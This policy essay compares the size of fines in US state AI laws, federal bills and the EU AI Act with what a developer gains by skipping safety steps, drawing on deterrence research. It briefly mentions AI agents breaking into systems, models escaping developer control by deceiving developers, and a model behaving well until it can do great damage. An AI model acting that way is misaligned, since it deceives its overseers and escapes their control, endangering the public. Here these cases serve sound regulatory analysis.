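*Differential treatment of intentional and accidental violators* (Blondiau and Rousseau, 2011) examines how Belgian authorities punish environmental violations with and without harm, using 1,313 criminal judgments from Flanders and 610 fining decisions from Brussels made between 2003 and 2006. Most of the cases without harm involved missing paperwork, such as an environmental permit, while the cases with harm involved contamination.

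Their model predicts that an authority that wants to maximise social welfare will base fines on the harm, or the potential harm if none occurred, while one that wants people to obey the rules will base fines on the violator's gain. The Belgian authorities seemed to do some of both. They also punished deliberate violations more heavily, which is not always optimal under the model. A firm that deliberately takes large risks has more accidents and so may be easier to catch, in which case the multiplier should be smaller under Becker's rule.

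These data show how authorities set the two kinds of sanction, but not how well either deters firms. A missing permit and a chemical leak are different violations, so even a large difference in how often firms repeated them would be weak evidence about how the timing of a penalty affects deterrence.

The Bestfoods study comes closer to a useful comparison. Before and after the ruling, operating plants faced act-based rules under a separate federal law on how they produced, handled and disposed of hazardous waste. Pollution still rose when parent companies' liability for cleanups weakened. Akey and Appel take this as evidence that the rules were an imperfect substitute for liability, because regulators know too little about individual plants. The finding supports Shavell's case for using both, although it does not show what would have happened if the rules had weakened and liability had stayed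 the same.

Laboratory experiments can control the sanctions exactly. Angelova, Armantier, Attanasi and Hiriart (2014), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, had participants play firms that could spend money to make an accident less likely. Participants invested more under strict liability or a fault-based rule than with no liability, and the two rules worked equally well. Firms that could not fully compensate the victims invested as much as firms that could.

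The theory allows for that last result, even though it appears to contradict the studies of Texas and Superfund. A judgment-proof party may still have enough to lose for liability to deter it, like the person with $600 in Shavell's example, and experimenters can easily give participants enough for this to happen. A 1-in-1,000 risk is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, since most participants would never see an accident.

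### What carries over to AI companies

These studies mostly concern common violations by many firms, and measurable damage. Only a few companies are building the most capable AI models, and the worst harm these companies might cause has never happened.

The most obvious difficulty would be measuring whether a policy works. Researchers could detect a 9.4% fall in injuries at 409 workplaces because people get hurt at work every year. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. There would be one catastrophe every 50 years on average. If inspections halved the risk, there would be one every 100 years, so decades might pass before anyone could tell whether the inspections had helped. Researchers could get results sooner by counting smaller incidents, but they would have to assume that whatever prevents those also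 prevents catastrophes.

The findings on limited assets probably carry over best to AI developers, because they depend on how harm compares with assets, not on a firm's absolute size. The example developer has $100 billion, so it is like a large Texas oil producer when it risks a $5 billion accident, which it could pay for, but more like the smallest producers when it risks a $1 trillion catastrophe. AI companies can also set up subsidiaries or sell risky projects to firms with fewer assets, as polluters and oil producers have done.

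Requiring bonds worked in Texas but might not work for AI. When small producers could not afford a bond, larger firms with better records took over their wells. If the example developer could not obtain cover for $1 trillion, no larger AI company could pay for the catastrophe in its place. Insurers could also judge an oil producer by its past violations, but a developer's record would be much less useful for predicting a kind of accident that has never happened.

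Inspecting AI developers should be easier in one respect, because a regulator could visit every major one several times a year. It could also use Harrington's approach and watch a company more closely after it skipped a test or concealed an incident. This works only if the company can offend and recover, so it suits missed tests and late reports but not a catastrophe. The workplace inspectors, however, knew how to recognise and fix an unguarded machine, while an AI inspector may find a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

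With so few developers, all of them would hear about a fine against one. That would strengthen deterrence if they took it as a sign that the regulator was serious. But the regulator would have fewer cases in which to establish a reputation than one that oversees hundreds of paper mills. A large developer can also afford to challenge a fine for years, and may have enough political influence to weaken the regulator.

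In the Bestfoods results, pollution rose most at plants whose parents were publicly traded, were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and at those whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. An AI company that is short of money, or whose managers hold large stock options, may likewise be less careful than its size alone would suggest.

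## What current and proposed AI laws penalise

The act-based sanction economists describe would charge the example developer $1 billion for the danger it creates by skipping its safety step. The American AI laws mostly fine developers for failing to publish a safety plan, report an incident or keep their own promises, and none imposes a sanction of this kind. Under the European Union's law, a developer can also be fined for doing too little about the danger itself.

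| Law or bill | What triggers a fine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | At first, any breach; after amendments, mainly a breach that caused harm or an imminent threat | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Breach of a duty to publish, to report or to follow the company's own plan | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Breach of similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
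| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act 2.0 | Similar duties, plus audits and certified filings | Bill, November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent breach, including of the duty to reduce systemic risks | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Breach of duties to publish, report and undergo audits, or defiance of an emergency order | Bill, July 2026 |

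None of the laws in force fines a developer for causing a catastrophe. Ordinary liability covers that harm, but victims can recover no more than the company can pay.

### How SB 1047's penalties moved toward harm

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The July 2024 version of the bill would have let California's attorney general seek a penalty for any violation. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

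The August 2024 amendments, which followed Anthropic's letter, kept those percentages but allowed the attorney general to seek the penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. A court could still order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

Suppose the example developer had spent $3 billion on computing power for its model. Under the July version, it could have owed $300 million for skipping a required step, the same amount it gains by skipping it. Under the August version, it would have owed the $300 million only if harm followed or the threat was imminent. With no imminent threat and a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, the expected penalty would have been $300,000. Even this overstates the deterrent, because a company facing $1 trillion in claims would have no money left to pay a penalty.

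### California's SB 53

After the veto, California passed a narrower law. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also follow the plan, but the law does not specify how safe the plan must make their models.

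The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if such a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about the risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own plan. The penalty for breaking the plan comes closest to penalising a dangerous choice. Skipping the safety step, however dangerous, violates SB 53 only if the example developer's plan promises that step. The company can also change the plan, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

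Legislators weakened the bill in response to its opponents after it first came before the committee. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also limited the reporting requirement for some types of incident to cases that cause harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured.

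The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were near misses that injured nobody. Under SB 53's definitions, a developer would have to report such an event only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California may therefore not learn about many of the events that would be most useful for estimating the probability of harm.

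### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to penalising risk itself. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

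Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators would amend it. Her proposed amendments were "a complete rewrite", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislative leaders strengthened them. She signed the final version in March 2026. It largely follows California's law and does not ban creating an unreasonable risk. The new maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

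New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and fees on developers will fund a new office to enforce the law. That office can also issue rules, so developers' duties may become more demanding without new legislation.

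Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The audits raise the chance of catching a company that skips a step it promised in its plan. But a company that carefully followed a weak plan would pass.

The RAISE Act 2.0 would raise fines to up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, PYMNTS reports. It would also require annual outside audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer's certification that the company's filings are accurate. The state would license the auditors and could limit a developer's computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Unlike fines, which make dangerous acts more expensive, a limit on computing power would prevent them.

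### Article 101 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Violations include refusing to hand over documents, giving misleading information and denying the Commission access to a model for testing.

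Developers can also be fined for failing to make a model safer. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, protect them against theft, and assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. A developer that published everything required but negligently did too little about a serious risk could therefore be fined before anyone was hurt. Of the laws in force, this comes closest to a fault-based penalty for risky acts.

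The EU AI Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, so the Commission has to judge whether a given precaution was worth taking, a burden that the theory predicts. Developers can point to an official code of practice to show that they comply, which makes the judgement easier in ordinary cases. The Commission also has to keep each fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, so a company can't assume that it would face the maximum.

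### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The developer would not be fined for the risk itself, but it would owe up to $10 million per violation per day if it disobeyed the order. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

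Developers would separately owe up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching duties to publish, report and undergo audits. Those with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would have to write a safety plan and follow it, as in California. They would also have to report any loss of control over a model, including near misses that injured no one, which California's definition leaves out.

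The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test resembles the economists' comparison of *g* with *qh*, but applies to the whole model rather than to each decision about it. Suppose the example developer's model would bring $10 billion in expected benefits and its only catastrophic risk is the $1 billion of expected harm from skipping the safety step. The model would pass the test even though skipping the step is a mistake, since it saves only $300 million.

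A developer that failed the test would have to explain what it planned to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier's findings would become public with some redactions, but the developer would not be fined for failing. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions. In that respect the bill would penalise a careless verifier more directly than a careless developer. Regulations setting minimum requirements for safety plans might partly close this gap.

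Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". An emergency order works only if officials recognise the danger in time, and they might not if a model behaves well until it can do great damage.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Developers would face fewer sets of rules, but the maximum fine for a continuing breach would rise from $1 million in California to $1 million a day. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill was still in committee in September, and Obernolte hoped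 for a hearing in November.

### The caps and the example developer

Suppose that skipping the safety step breaks the law and that the authority always finds out. The largest possible fines compare with the example developer's $300 million gain as follows:

| Law or bill | Largest fine | Share of the gain | What it would take to match the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.3% | 300 violations |
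| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million per violation | 1% | 100 repeat violations |
| RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation | $3 million a day | 1% a day | 100 days |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of a duty to publish, report or undergo an audit | $1 million a day | 0.3% a day | 300 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defiance of an order | $10 million a day | 3.3% a day | 30 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion (3% of $40 billion) | 400% | One fine |

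A single fine under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not deter the company even if detection were certain. The penalties that legislators removed would not have deterred it either, since the original RAISE Act's $30 million is a tenth of the $300 million gain. The $3 million daily rate in the RAISE Act 2.0 would reach $90 million in 30 days. At the $1 million daily rate for a first violation, the fine would take 300 days to match the gain.

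SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so these companies could easily pay more. Act-based sanctions have the advantage that a company can afford them even when it could never pay for the harm. American legislators have chosen such sanctions but set the fines too low to use this advantage.

Daily fines partly make up for weak detection, because the total fine grows the longer a violation goes undiscovered. If a regulator took 200 days to notice a repeat violation, the company would owe $600 million under the RAISE Act 2.0. But a daily rate does nothing about violations that nobody ever discovers, and it adds little if the violation lasts only a day.

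The maximum EU fine of $1.2 billion would deter the developer from taking the $300 million shortcut if the Commission imposed it for at least a quarter of violations. For the expected fine to equal the $1 billion of expected harm, the Commission would have to impose the maximum about 83% of the time. If it usually charged a third of the maximum, or $400 million, it would need to catch three in four violations to deter the shortcut.

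A cap based on revenue also deters young companies poorly. A developer with $2 billion in revenue could owe at most $60 million, but it might gain as much from skipping a step, and create as much danger, as a developer twenty times its size.

### What the test leaves out

The table's most important omission is that the risky choice may not break the law. Under the American laws, whether it does depends mostly on what the company has promised. Under the EU's law, it depends on whether the Commission can show that the company was at least negligent.

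One decision can also lead a developer to breach several duties. The example developer might skip a promised step, publish a misleading account of its testing and then fail to report an incident. Under SB 53 it could be fined $3 million, still only 1% of the gain. The result would change if a court counted each day or each affected user as a separate violation, but unlike the newer bills, neither SB 53 nor the current RAISE Act provides for daily fines.

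Court orders may matter more than the fines. Suppose the company saves $200 million by skipping the step and gains another $100 million by releasing its model early. If a court then orders it to carry out the step, it keeps only the $100 million. A fine of $3 million a day would cancel that gain after 34 days, instead of 100 days for the full $300 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow the federal attorney general to seek such orders as well as fines.

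The FRONTIER Act's fines for defying an emergency order would be less effective on their own. The example developer earns about $110 million a day. If the model under the order brought in a quarter of that, obeying would lose the company about $27 million in revenue a day, while the fine for disobeying would be $10 million a day. The company would save some running costs by obeying, which would narrow the difference, but the threat of prison would probably do more than the fine to make its managers obey.

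The table also leaves out lawsuits and reputation. Someone injured by a model could use a company's breach of its own safety plan as evidence that it was careless, and customers might leave after a public case. A developer fined $1 million may lose far more than that in business if its customers care about safety.

### Fines for breaching procedural duties

A fine meant only to get a document published need not exceed the gain from a dangerous choice. If a transparency report costs $500,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine is enough, because anyone can check whether the report is on the company's website and detection is almost certain. The caps on fines are reasonable for duties like this.

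These fines are much too low to make a company disclose information it badly wants to hide. As in the earlier example of bad publicity, suppose that news of an incident would cost the developer $300 million in business and that a concealed incident has a 10% chance of becoming public. Concealment would then cost the developer $30 million on average, and SB 53 would add only $100,000 in expected fines, which is too little to make much difference.

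SB 53 deals with this partly by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. If a confidential report has a 1% chance of leaking, reporting costs the developer $3 million on average, and the developer is better off reporting. In this example, confidentiality gives the company a much stronger reason to report than the fine does. But it also means the public and other developers learn less.

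Procedural duties can also make other sanctions work better. A court can compare a published plan with what the company did, and an incident report may lead an authority to investigate. But penalties for breaching these duties apply to proxies for safety, so a company can meet every deadline and still take a risk that is not worth taking.

### Why legislators chose this mix

Supporters of the American approach argue that the government does not yet know enough to judge the risk directly. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later laws will need. They say California still has to strengthen, among other things, its capacity to evaluate models and to obtain enough information about serious incidents.

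*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, also argues that regulation should start with required transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is close to Anthropic's 2024 argument for leaving companies room to experiment, and Anthropic supported SB 53.

The argument explains why the laws penalise breaches of procedure, but not why the fines are so small. A state can be unsure how dangerous a model is and still be certain that a company lied about its tests, so it could raise the fine for lying without a better estimate of *q*. One possible defence of the small fines is that the wording of these duties is new and vague, so large fines might make companies too cautious or lead them to publish plans that promise very little.

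Politics is a simpler explanation for the lower penalties. The California committee's analysis lists the lower penalty among changes made to answer the bill's opponents, who included two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. In New York, Hochul pushed hard for lower penalties, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which calls the final amounts "modest".

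The critics want different things. Some supporters of the original RAISE Act, such as Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI, wanted the state to protect people before harm occurred. Small fines for procedural breaches do little to achieve this if companies treat them as a cost of doing business. Others object mainly to the number of laws. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate standard conflicts with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law.

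### Enforcement so far

Nobody can have been fined yet under the New York and Illinois laws, because neither takes effect until 2027. New York has opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January. The state can act against those that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

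California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August. Both powers are too recent to provide good evidence on deterrence. How often authorities use them will matter as much as the maximum penalties, particularly in Europe, where the largest fine would deter the example developer only if the company believed it had a substantial chance of having to pay.
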